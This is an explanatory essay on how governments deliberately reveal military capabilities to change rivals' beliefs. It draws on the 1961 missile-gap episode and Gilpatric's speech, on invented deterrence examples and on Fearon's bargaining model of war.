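# Deliberate disclosure of military capabilities to change an adversary's beliefs

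## What a disclosure is meant to change

Capability disclosure means deliberately letting a rival learn what one's forces or technology can or cannot do. Armed forces usually hide their abilities so that nobody can prepare against them. A government discloses when it expects to gain more from changing the rival's beliefs than it loses by giving up the secret. In October 1961, for example, Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy secretary of defense, publicly described US nuclear strength, which showed Soviet leaders that the US government no longer believed they were ahead in missiles. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study for a Washington defense institute, lists the usual means: speeches, parades, flyovers, arms shows, hardware left in view of satellites, and deliberate leaks to the press by officials.

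### Disclosure, threat, leak and bluff

Lewis (1989) defined deliberate capability revelation as the intentional release of authentic information about previously covert American capabilities to change an adversary's assessment of the military balance. This early definition appears in *Getting More Deterrence out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a note RAND prepared after an Air Force general asked whether revealing hidden weapons could help prevent a war. Capability disclosure is somewhat broader, because a government can also disclose a weakness, or an ability that it never hid but that its rival has misjudged.

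A threat is a claim about intentions rather than capabilities. In a 1962 interview that the CIA (1962) kept on file, for example, Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, told the journalist Stewart Alsop that the United States would defend Berlin with all its weapons if it had to. States often combine threats with disclosures, since a threat is useless without the means to carry it out. But the two address different doubts, and showing weapons does little to sway a rival that already takes them seriously and doubts the will to use them.

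A leak is information that gets out without anyone in authority having decided to release it. The distinction between a leak and a disclosure depends on who made that decision, so a story that a minister plants in a newspaper is a disclosure, even if the newspaper calls it a leak.

A bluff, unlike a true disclosure, is false. Mahnken's "selective disclosure" covers both, because it includes hinting at weapons that do not exist. Some of the benefits he describes, such as a rival wasting money on defences, do not depend on the hint being true. There is still a good reason to distinguish bluffs from true disclosures. Lewis warned that a rival may come to dismiss a government as a habitual manipulator, and after that even its true disclosures are worth little.

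Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects to the Pentagon's habit of using "capability" as a synonym for equipment. A capability is the ability to do something, and a tank or ship is only a tool for doing it. Disclosure can therefore usually be partial. A navy, for example, can reveal that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping secret the sensors and fire-control system that make the shot possible.

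### Deterrence, reassurance and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain. In an invented case, Arden holds an island that its neighbour Borland wants. Borland values the island at 10 and would lose 30 if a landing failed. If *p* is the chance that Arden's coastal missiles stop the landing, Borland's expected gain is 10 × (1 − *p*) and its expected cost is 30 × *p*. The cost is larger whenever *p* is above one quarter.

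Arden has forty missiles hidden in caves, which would stop a landing six times out of ten. Borland's staff believes there are only ten and puts *p*, the chance that they stop a landing, at 0.2. On that estimate, the landing looks worth trying because its expected gain is 8 and its expected cost is 6. On the true figure, the gain is 4 and the cost is 18. Arden's missiles would probably win the battle, but they won't prevent it while Borland underestimates them. Arden can deter the landing without showing all forty, as long as it shows enough to raise Borland's estimate of *p* above 0.25.

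Holmes quotes Henry Kissinger, later the American secretary of state, who expressed the same idea by describing deterrence as the product of capability, will and the adversary's belief in both. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula correctly implies that there is no deterrence if any of them is zero. The political scientist Robert Jervis similarly argued in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence can misfire when the two sides hold different beliefs about how much harm the defender can do or how likely it is to do it.

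Deterrence also requires reassurance, which means convincing a rival that it will not be attacked or lose its weapons if it holds back. Borland might see forty missiles and conclude that Arden is about to close Borland's main port. If Borland expects an attack whatever it does, it gains nothing by holding back, and a stronger threat from Arden only adds to the pressure to act first.

Nuclear weapons make this problem much more acute. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with forces that survive such an attack. Alsop explained the difference with American examples in the article that accompanied the McNamara interview. In the late 1950s, nearly all US nuclear striking power was at some 42 above-ground bomber bases, and one hydrogen bomb on each might have all but eliminated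 it. By the autumn of 1962, the US had radars to detect missiles coming from the north, and half of its 1,500 bombers could take off within fifteen minutes. The Air Force was also putting missiles underground. The Pentagon's rule of thumb was that the Soviet Union would need eight missiles to knock out one buried American missile.

### The secret doomsday machine

Most writers on this subject mention Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, an American general, acting on his own, sends bombers against the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then tells the president that his country has built a doomsday machine, which will automatically destroy all life on earth if a nuclear attack occurs. When the president's adviser, Dr. Strangelove, protests that the whole point of such a machine "is lost... if you keep it a secret", the ambassador explains that his government was going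 to announce it the following Monday.

The Soviet doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* would work perfectly as a weapon, but it was worthless as a deterrent because the Americans didn't know it existed. Lindley (2009) draws the general rule from the scene: "No threats made, no fear created." A deranged general would probably have attacked anyway, but a president who knew about the machine would have had a powerful reason to make sure that no single general could start a war.

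The film's opening narration mentions that rumours of an ultimate weapon had circulated among Western leaders for over a year. The rumours changed nothing because nobody could say what the Soviets were building or why. When the ambassador finally reveals the doomsday machine, General Turgidson calls it a trick. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) take his reaction as a fair picture of what happens when a government claims a secret capability without offering proof. They also point out that the film makes disclosure too easy. Moscow could have announced the machine without losing any military advantage, because it did not depend on secrecy to function, as many real secret weapons do.

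Mahnken notes that the Soviet Union later fielded its own version of the doomsday machine, called Perimetr, and for some time kept it secret too. He also quotes George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, on secret weapons programmes in general: "There's no deterrence in a black program."

The suspicion that a state has secret weapons can deter a rival, even though a particular weapon the rival has never heard of cannot. Mahnken suggests that a state that has several times revealed something it had hidden may earn a reputation for having more in reserve, and Lewis thought that a cautious enemy who respected American technology might frighten himself. Even this suspicion depends on something the rival has already seen.

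### McNamara's three tests

In the 1962 interview, Alsop asked McNamara whether nuclear weapons could be a rational instrument of policy. McNamara answered that a country without usable military power has no real foundation for its policy, and he gave three tests. The country must have the power to support its policy, it must know that it has that power, and the other side must know it too and believe that the country will use the power if its vital interests are at stake.

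The requirement to know one's own power was the main issue in 1962. American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to have between 600 and 800 intercontinental missiles by then. According to the newer estimates that Alsop reported, the hundredth had become operational only a few weeks before. "This nation created a myth of its own weakness," McNamara said, referring to the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviets were far ahead. He blamed incomplete intelligence and said that the end of the myth had made it possible to take a firm line with adversaries and reassure friends. The new administration's extra spending contributed little to the change, since most of the new weapons were not yet in place. The United States already had much of the strength but had not known how it compared with the Soviet Union's.

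An adversary must believe both that a capability exists and that its owner would use it. Disclosure mainly helps with the first belief, because the second concerns the owner's intentions. McNamara said that threatening to answer the Berlin Wall with nuclear weapons would have deterred no one, because no one would have believed the threat.

### Beliefs about beliefs

McNamara's tests are about who knows what, which the island example can show exactly. A first-order belief is a belief about the facts, such as Borland's mistaken belief that Arden has ten missiles. A second-order belief is a belief about the other side's beliefs, such as Arden's correct belief that Borland thinks Arden has ten.

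Now suppose a Borland fishing crew photographs the caves. Borland's staff counts forty missiles and quietly cancels the landing. Borland now has the facts right, but Arden is wrong about what Borland believes. Arden still expects an invasion and calls up its reserves, which Borland may well mistake for the start of an attack.

Then an agent tells Arden about the photographs. Both governments know that there are forty missiles, and Arden knows that Borland knows. But Borland does not know that Arden has learned of the photographs, so it can keep threatening an invasion it has already given up, in the hope that Arden will make concessions to avert it.

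Arden can make the size of its arsenal common knowledge by parading all forty missiles and seating Borland's military attaché beside its own ministers. Everyone on the platform sees the missiles and sees the others see them, so both sides know the number, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Borland can then no longer pretend to be unimpressed and expect Arden to believe it. A private meeting could create the same common knowledge between the two governments, but a parade also reaches allies, voters and third countries.

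### Four beliefs worth correcting

The most familiar target is a rival that underrates the discloser's strength, as Borland did. The discloser wants the rival to drop an attack or a demand that it would otherwise have made. Lewis worried that the better the United States hid its most advanced weapons, the more the Soviet Union might overestimate its own chances. Mahnken makes the same argument about China and Russia, which might feel emboldened to use force. The danger is plausible but perhaps not common. Lewis thought that military staffs tend towards pessimism, and that the Soviets probably did not often underestimate American strength by much.

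A rival may also know that it is weak but think that its adversary overrates its strength. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, knew how few missiles he had, but he could misjudge how much Washington had found out. Mahnken describes President Kennedy as calling Khrushchev's bluff by letting him know that the United States was aware of its own lead. The rival's mistake here is a second-order one, about what its adversary believes, and the disclosure is meant to make it stop bluffing and give up whatever it hoped to win that way. Displaying the disclosing state's own weapons may do nothing to correct that mistake. The disclosing state has to show what it knows about the rival's weapons, which may reveal how it found out.

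Other rivals fear that we can disarm them. A government that doubts whether its missiles would survive a first strike has reason to fire early in a crisis, keep its forces on a hair trigger, or build many more missiles. A disclosure meant to persuade it to wait has to show the limits of our forces or why an attack on the rival's could not succeed. Alsop outlined such a case: even if the United States destroyed nine tenths of the Soviet missiles and bombers, the rest could still ruin the major cities of Europe and America. McNamara even saw advantages in the Soviets having a secure retaliatory force.

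Mahnken suggests that the United States might benefit if its competitors worried about the safety of their nuclear forces, because they would then spend money on protecting them and have less for conventional arms. It is hard to encourage this worry while reassuring the same rival, and the choice depends on whether a government is more afraid of the rival's conventional forces or of its acting hastily in a crisis. An official can also frighten a rival by accident. Lewis imagined the United States learning to see through the oceans and proving it by dropping sonar buoys over every Soviet submarine at sea. Soviet leaders would no longer underrate American strength, but they would also learn that their submarines, the forces best placed to survive a first strike, were no longer safe. Lewis expected such a gesture to do more harm than good.

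Finally, a rival may not see a danger that both sides share, such as a nuclear weapon that an officer could fire without orders. By 1962 the Pentagon had introduced an electronic "permissive link" to block unauthorised firing. But locking American weapons did not secure Soviet ones, and a war that began with a stolen Soviet weapon or a mistaken launch would still have killed Americans. The state making the disclosure therefore wants its rival to copy the safety device, although it would lose if the rival copied a weapon it had revealed.

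### What an official has to decide, in order

The official needs to identify the rival's mistaken belief, and to have some evidence that the rival holds it and that it is driving the rival's conduct. Lewis was sceptical that such beliefs drive conduct. He argued that nations mostly arrive at crises for political reasons, and that the military balance measures their competition but does not cause it. Arden would do better to keep its caves shut if Borland would land on the island whatever the odds because its government would otherwise fall.

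The main drawback of revealing a capability is that the rival may take countermeasures to blunt it. The severity of this problem varies greatly from case to case. Green and Long observe that a new tank still works after the enemy has heard about it, whereas a clandestine capability loses much of its military value once the rival knows how it works. Their example is the reported American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by electronic and cyber means. If North Korea understood which flaws the method exploited, it could repair them.

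A statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and that nobody can check is called cheap talk, and rivals normally disbelieve it. Hard evidence is information the rival can check for itself, such as a test it can observe. Declaratory policy, what officials say publicly about how they would use their forces, often needs hard evidence before a rival will take it seriously. A disclosure's effect also depends on its audience. A new way of detecting submarines would alarm a Soviet fleet commander but might mean very little to the political leaders who decide on war. Lewis thought that most technical revelations would reach such leaders only after several layers of staff had diluted or distorted them.

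To judge whether a disclosure worked, officials should decide beforehand what the rival would do differently if its belief had changed, and where that would be visible. The rival's statements are poor evidence. For example, Lewis recalls that Stalin pretended to be unimpressed by the American atomic bomb, at least until the Soviet Union had its own.

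## The Gilpatric speech of October 1961, step by step

The belief that Roswell Gilpatric set out to correct in 1961 began as an American mistake about bombers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection for the CIA, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers overhead. Air Force intelligence guessed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. After adding assumptions about factory floor space and work shifts, it projected that by the early 1960s the Soviets would have some 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

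Economists at the CIA then noticed that the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making bombers in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, so the forecast was about twice as high as it should have been.

In November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States expected to have 65 by 1961. The forecast was frightening because so many missiles could have wiped out the exposed American bomber bases in a surprise attack. Kaplan found no solid evidence for the Soviet figure. In his account, Air Force analysts had essentially kept the 500 from their old bomber forecast and changed "bombers"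 to "missiles".

Some evidence pointed the other way. By August 1958, the Soviets had tested only six intercontinental missiles, and an American manufacturer estimated that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. But analysts could not tell how long to wait for more tests before concluding that none were coming. The armed services also had money at stake. The Air Force, which wanted a large missile force of its own, made the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, made the lowest. The official estimate of August 1960 contained 36 dissenting footnotes.

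### Kennedy and the gap

Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned that the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964, when the Soviets would have several times as many missiles as the United States. In his rough calculation, there would be a stalemate as long as Soviet striking power, Soviet defences and the vulnerability of American forces together were no greater than American striking power, American defences and Soviet vulnerability. He expected the balance to tip heavily towards the Soviets.

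Kennedy expected the Soviets to use their missiles as a shield for smaller advances, including limited wars, subversion and "the vicious blackmail of our allies". He thought this was more likely than a nuclear attack.

President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap. An aide had traced the history of the bomber scare for him, and U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. But he never told Congress about the U-2. His critics in the Senate heard mainly the Air Force's figures, and many concluded that the president was deluded or misled. Kennedy kept using the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign.

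### McNamara's unplanned disclosure

Robert McNamara's first priority as Kennedy's defense secretary was to determine the size of the missile gap. After three or four weeks, he and his deputy, Gilpatric, concluded that the gap favored the United States. In *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he recalled that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. Missiles carried only a small part of either total.

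In early February 1961, McNamara invited the Pentagon press corps to his office for drinks. When the reporters asked about the missile gap, he told them there was one, but in America's favour. He believed he was speaking off the record, but according to Kennedy's biographer Richard Reeves, the session was "not for attribution", which meant reporters could print what he said without naming him. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, describes Kennedy in bed the next morning, reading in a *New York Times* headline that his own defense study had found no evidence of a gap. Republicans, perhaps jokingly, called for a new election. On 8 February, Kennedy told reporters that it was too early to judge whether a gap existed.

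Reeves thinks Kennedy was lying, since both Eisenhower and CIA briefers had told him there was no missile gap. This may be too harsh. McNamara had good evidence for what he said about total nuclear strength, and he later said that the American lead in missiles had been clear too. But the intelligence agencies had not yet agreed that the United States led in missiles. Their latest joint estimate still forecast a Soviet force of 50 to 200 missiles by the middle of 1961, depending on the agency.

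Moscow learned little from the episode, because an unnamed official had said the United States was ahead and the president had then declined to confirm it.

### The count comes down

Satellite photographs eventually settled the question. In August 1960, the first successful mission of the Corona satellite programme produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In December, another mission photographed a missile site at Plesetsk, in northern Russia.

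The CIA also had a source inside the Soviet military, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in military intelligence. In the spring of 1961, he told his American and British handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous missile programme when it hardly existed.

Analysts did not want to make such a large revision on one man's word. To show that the Soviets had few missiles, they also had to examine nearly every place where missiles might be. In June 1961, they lowered their estimate but admitted that they might have found few missiles only because their coverage was poor. The pictures improved over the summer, and many suspected sites turned out to have no missiles or to be in an early stage of construction.

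The table gives three successive estimates of the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers, or of the launchers themselves. The first row comes from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the second from Bird and Bird, and the third from the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*.

| Estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
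|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, for mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961, for mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| 21 September 1961, current strength | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |

In the September estimate, the analysts attributed the low number to the design of the first Soviet intercontinental missile, which was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely. They believed Soviet leaders decided around 1958 to build only a few and to concentrate on a better model. They expected the force to reach 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. They also confirmed that the Soviets already had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

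The new September estimate of 10 to 25 was still too high. At the JFK Library forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kaplan said the true number for 1961 was four. The American Prospect (1994) wrongly attributes the figure of four to the September estimate.

### Why the administration spoke in October

The administration now knew that Khrushchev's missile boasts were hollow, and he was using them to weaken Western resolve over Berlin. According to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare, telling him that it knew might deflate him, but it might also look like a threat, push the Soviets to catch up faster and show them how good American intelligence had become.

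The news was already getting out. On 25 September, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, Stewart's brother and a leading promoter of the missile gap claim, reported that the Soviets had "well under 50" intercontinental missiles. But the government had not publicly endorsed his figure. On 11 October, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he had done enough to convince Soviet leaders that the United States would meet force with force in Berlin. Kennedy listed the increases in American forces since January but did not mention the size of Soviet forces.

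In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric explained the decision to go further. The administration wanted the speech to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was ready to take on any threat around Berlin, and to persuade its NATO allies to accept "flexible response". Under this doctrine, NATO should meet a conventional attack with conventional forces and keep nuclear weapons as a last resort.

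Advertising nuclear superiority could help the United States persuade its allies to buy more tanks and infantry. In 1954, to save money, NATO had cut its goal from 92 divisions to 30 and planned to make up the difference with nuclear weapons. According to McNamara, some people feared that moving away from an early nuclear response would weaken deterrence and make a Soviet attack more likely. A public account of American nuclear strength could help to answer that fear. The Americans could present the new conventional forces as an addition to a powerful nuclear guarantee and deny that they wanted troops because the guarantee had weakened.

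Gilpatric gave another motive in a separate interview with WGBH. After the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, the administration did not want Khrushchev to think it felt weak. Gilpatric described the October speech as the culmination of a series of statements that he, McNamara and their colleague Paul Nitze had made to "get the word out". Reeves emphasises Kennedy's own responsibility for the problem, writing that the president was afraid the Soviet Union and other countries might believe what he had said during the campaign.

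### Who wrote and approved it

Gilpatric remembered the speech as a joint effort across the administration. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and "people like Adam Yarmolinsky", one of McNamara's assistants, prepared parts of it. Gilpatric and McNamara worked over the draft together. Gilpatric then took it to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, who made some changes and cleared it. Kennedy also read it in advance.

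Reeves gives Kennedy a much larger role, writing that the president decided he had to release some real numbers, sent Gilpatric to deliver them and edited the text "line by line and number by number".

Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who had worked at the RAND Corporation, claimed in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that he wrote part of the speech. Hawkins (2023), in *Daniel Ellsberg*, quotes him on the passages he drafted. Half a century later, Ellsberg realised that they contained a threat that the Soviets would be taking "an unacceptable risk of U.S. first use of nuclear weapons" if their armoured divisions blocked American patrols on the roads to Berlin.

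The three accounts are mostly consistent. Gilpatric did not name Ellsberg, but his list of contributors was clearly incomplete. Kennedy could have both read and edited the speech beforehand, though Gilpatric mentioned no edits by him. Hawkins goes too far in treating the whole speech as Ellsberg's, since Ellsberg wrote only of draft passages. Time magazine reported within days that both Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. This approval mattered more to Moscow than who had written which paragraph, because it meant that Gilpatric was speaking for the government.

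### What Gilpatric told the Business Council

Gilpatric spoke to the Business Council at the Homestead in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October (*Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense*, 1961). The long excerpts that Time published start with Berlin, where the United States and its allies had reinforced their garrisons. Washington had also called up some 150,000 reservists. Gilpatric called these "quick-fix measures" and argued that America's real strength was much broader. He said American confidence came from "a sober appreciation of the relative military power of the two sides".

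He then listed some of that power. The United States had 600 heavy bombers and many more medium bombers, which could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in flight. Aircraft carriers and land-based forces near the Soviet Union could deliver hundreds of megatons more. According to Weapons and Warfare, he also counted dozens of intercontinental missiles and six Polaris submarines armed with nuclear missiles. Altogether, the country had tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles, with more than one warhead for each.

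The last figure was the most dramatic, but it included tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, so it was a poor measure of how much the United States could drop on Soviet territory.

Gilpatric's most important claim was that, after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States would still have a second-strike capability "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". If *U* is the size of the American force, *S* the size of the Soviet force and *f* the fraction of American weapons that would survive, he was claiming that *f* × *U* is at least as large as *S*.

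With McNamara's figures of 6,000 and 300 warheads, this is true as long as one American warhead in twenty survives. The American Prospect gives a lower American total for the time of the speech, a little over 3,400 deliverable bombs, which would require about one in eleven to survive. These sums are crude because warheads differ greatly in power, but they suggest that Gilpatric had a lot of room for error.

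In 1958, Kennedy had predicted that the American forces left after a Soviet attack might be too small to deter one. His administration now said that enough would survive. But a country that could match the whole Soviet force after being attacked would be far stronger if it struck first. Gilpatric said that the United States did not seek to settle disputes by violence, but the published passages of his speech contain no assurance that Soviet weapons would be safe from an American attack.

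The Pentagon, he said next, was speeding up deliveries of Polaris submarines, increasing production of the Minuteman missile and protecting its weapons from attack by hardening, hiding or moving them. He then argued for flexible response. If the United States had only "the big ones", a small attack might force it to choose between general war and a political retreat, so the West also needed stronger conventional forces. Finally, he contrasted Soviet "bluster" about rocket attacks with "the hard facts of United States nuclear superiority".

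### What he left out

In the excerpts, Gilpatric gave no figure for Soviet missiles and did not explain how Washington had learned about them, mentioning neither satellites nor spies. Hawkins writes that the Americans called the bluff by pointing out that the Soviets had four missiles at Plesetsk, but nothing in the excerpts supports this.

Protecting the sources was very important. Penkovsky was passing documents to the West and would continue until August 1962. An exact figure might have helped Soviet investigators work out that someone with access to missile secrets was leaking them. If the Soviets had learned how much Corona could photograph, they could have tried to hide new launch sites from it. The September estimate was top secret, and the version the State Department's historians later published still has gaps where the analysts described their evidence.

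Leaving out the number also meant that a mistake in the estimate would not have embarrassed Gilpatric. The Air Force still thought the Soviets had about 50 launchers, most of the intelligence community thought they had 10 to 25, and the true number was probably four. His comparison held for all of these figures.

Gilpatric was less candid about Europe. He dismissed Soviet rocket threats against NATO's European members as bluster, although the September estimate had confirmed that hundreds of medium-range missiles could reach them. American superiority might deter the Soviets from firing those missiles, but it could not stop them once they were launched.

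### Why a deputy secretary, and why so dry

Gilpatric's real audience was Khrushchev and other world leaders. Reeves suggests that the businessmen in Virginia might have wondered why he was telling them all this. The Business Council was a convenient place to reach foreign leaders because a Pentagon official could give it a routine talk on defence and expect the press to report it.

Gilpatric did not explain in the 1986 interview why he was chosen to give the speech. The administration probably wanted an authoritative statement that did not have Kennedy challenging Khrushchev in person. Ellsberg had earlier written a speech for Kennedy that would have called Khrushchev's bluff. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, warned Ellsberg that it did not suit the president's more conciliatory style, and Kennedy did not use it. A deputy secretary was senior enough to speak for the Pentagon, but Khrushchev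 could dismiss his words more easily than a president's. Gilpatric also had less to explain than Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, or McNamara, who had already caused embarrassment by denying it.

The history on Weapons and Warfare calls the presentation "deliberately dry", and Reeves calls it "saber-describing" rather than saber-rattling. Soviet staff officers could compare the speech's list of bombers and submarines with their own figures, and the list was less of a personal insult to Khrushchev than mocking his boasts would have been.

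The historian Michael Beschloss, whom Hawkins quotes, thought the speech still "violated the President's own rule against backing an enemy into a dangerous corner". The choice of speaker and tone could only partly soften the message, because its content was humiliating. Kennedy himself waited until 8 November to tell a press conference that the United States "would not trade places with anyone in the world".

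The speech may not have been the only channel. According to Weapons and Warfare, American officials made sure the message reached Moscow by briefing NATO allies, "complete with pictures", in a way that the KGB was almost certain to pick up. This would have solved the problem of protecting sources by letting Moscow learn that the Americans had photographs without Washington having to publish any.

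The evidence for this story is thin, since the history cites no document or witness for it. Gilpatric recalled that he went to Europe immediately after the speech and met the British, Italian and West German defence ministers, and he said that having the data in public made those negotiations easier. He did not mention pictures or the KGB. The briefings would also have made sense even if nobody expected them to leak, because the allied governments themselves needed convincing.

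### Which beliefs moved

The historian Timothy Naftali said at the JFK Library forum that Soviet leaders knew they were behind in missiles and feared the United States would take advantage of it. In late 1959, Khrushchev had decided to cut his conventional forces, spend more on consumers and put his military budget into missiles that would take years to develop. He had to hide the Soviet weakness until those missiles were ready.

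Khrushchev's cover-up depended on what Americans believed, and he had good information about that. John Prados, another historian at the forum, pointed out that the Soviets had recruited William Whalen, an American army colonel who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could see the national intelligence estimates. Khrushchev could therefore learn that American analysts were greatly overestimating his missile force, which anyone could have suspected from reading Kennedy's speeches.

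In 1958, Kennedy had predicted that the Soviets would be "as well aware as we of their advantage" and would exploit it without going to war. He was wrong about the advantage, but the Soviets behaved roughly as he had predicted. Khrushchev could make threats backed by missiles he did not have, as long as the Americans thought he had them.

By late September 1961, Washington's first-order belief was nearly right, but this put no pressure on Khrushchev as long as he thought the Americans were still fooled. Gilpatric's speech was best suited to changing that second-order belief. Alsop's column had given Khrushchev a reason to doubt it, and the speech, which the president had approved, gave him a much better one. He now had strong grounds to believe that Washington knew the truth, and Washington could assume that he had heard the speech.

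Whalen or another spy might have told Khrushchev about the September estimate before Gilpatric spoke, but a public speech would still have made a difference. While the Americans kept quiet, Khrushchev could go on threatening Western Europe, where people did not know what the analysts knew. After 21 October, the allies had heard the American assessment too, and he had to expect them to take his claims less seriously. The facts were now much closer to common knowledge, although the speech omitted the number and the sources, which left some room for doubt.

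Khrushchev could also check Gilpatric's claim of Soviet inferiority against what he knew of his own forces, while the businessmen at Hot Springs had to take Gilpatric's word for it. But the claim was general, so he could not tell from it whether the Americans had counted his launchers or had guessed correctly. If NATO governments did see pictures, and he heard about it, that would have removed much of his uncertainty.

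The speech corrected a first-order belief among American voters and many Europeans, who had been hearing for four years that the Soviets were ahead. Reeves's account implies that Kennedy worried Khrushchev believed this too, but Khrushchev seems unlikely to have believed it if Soviet leaders knew they were behind. He had better reason to wonder whether the Americans knew their own strength. Gilpatric told WGBH that the administration wanted to show Khrushchev that "we didn't feel we were in a weak position".

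## Deciding whether to reveal or conceal

Gilpatric's speech put few American secrets at risk because he did not mention the satellites or Penkovsky. The choice is harder when the secret that would most impress a rival would also most help the rival prepare.

### Why hidden strength can lead to war

War destroys things both sides would rather keep, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why governments sometimes fail to reach one. In its example, two people are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives the winner the whole sum. If each has an even chance of winning, the fight is worth $30 to each, and both would rather split the money equally. But if both are sure they will win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

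Ignorance alone cannot explain such a war, because the two sides could compare what they know. Fearon argued that governments want good terms as well as peace, so a weak state has a reason to exaggerate its strength, which makes every claim of strength suspect. There may also be a reason for a strong state to hide its strength, because its rival could use the information to prepare.

Fearon saw both problems in the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost sure that Russia would win, and they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own untested army had improved. If Japan had simply said so, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. To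 persuade them, Japan might have had to explain how it planned to win, which could have spoiled the plan.

Suppose, for example, that states A and B both claim a territory worth 1 to each, and a war would do each side damage worth 0.1. A has a secret weapon that gives it a 0.7 chance of winning the whole territory. B does not know about the weapon and puts A's chance at 0.4.

A expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so it wants at least that share in a settlement. B thinks its own chance of winning is 0.6, so it expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war and will concede at most 0.5. No deal is acceptable to both, so they fight.

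Whenever B raises its estimate of A's chance of winning, the share it will concede rises by the same amount. At an estimate of 0.5, B will concede 0.6, which just makes a deal possible because A expects 0.6 from fighting. If B learns that the true figure is 0.7, it will concede up to 0.8, and any settlement that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is then better than war for both. If they settle at the midpoint, A gets 0.7, which is 0.1 more than it could expect from fighting.

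### The price of correcting the mistake

Now suppose that B uses what it has learned to build a partial defence, which cuts A's chance of winning by *d*, to 0.7 − *d*. The settlements that both prefer to war then run from 0.6 − *d* to 0.8 − *d*, with a midpoint of 0.7 − *d*. If A had kept the secret, it would have gone to war and expected 0.6, so it gains by disclosing only if *d* is below 0.1.

If *d* is 0.05, A gets 0.65 by disclosing, without a war. If *d* is 0.3, A gets only 0.4 by disclosing, so it does better to keep the secret and fight, even though the war wastes 0.2 in total and both governments are behaving rationally.

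The limit is 0.1 because peace saves the two sides a combined 0.2 in war losses, and A gets half of that saving. The limit would be different if one side had more bargaining power. If A could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could keep the whole saving, and disclosure would benefit A as long as *d* was below 0.2. If B could make that offer, it would give A barely more than 0.6 − *d*, and disclosure would not benefit A if *d* was above zero. A state that expects to have little bargaining power therefore has more reason to hide its weapons.

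A could also reveal less. Suppose it can raise B's estimate to 0.6 by showing what the weapon does, without helping B build a defence. B will then concede up to 0.7, A still wants at least 0.6, and the midpoint is 0.65. This is better for A than full disclosure if A would lose more than 0.05 by disclosing fully.

### What the numbers leave out

These results depend on several simplifying assumptions. Both governments care only about the average outcome, regardless of risk, and they can divide the territory wherever they choose. B believes what A shows it and finishes its defence before any fighting could start. Any agreement they reach lasts.

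The example also assumes that B infers nothing when A refuses an offer of 0.5. But A would refuse only if it expected more than 0.5 from war, so a thoughtful B would realize that A thinks its chance of winning is above 0.6. Fearon argues more generally that rational leaders should distrust their own estimates when they know the other side has secrets. He cites a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that two fully rational parties cannot keep disagreeing about the odds if each one's estimate and rationality are common knowledge.

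But if a refusal reliably earned a better offer, a weak A would refuse too. B cannot tell a strong A from a bluffing one, so it learns less from the refusal than the arithmetic implies. B would probably still raise its estimate somewhat, though perhaps not enough to prevent the war.

### Green and Long's two questions

Green and Long (2020) write in *Conceal or Reveal* that most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long argue that disclosure can benefit a state in a long peacetime rivalry. They also argue that it is easier to predict whether a state will disclose a capability by considering whether it has other ways to do the same job and how well the rival could respond.

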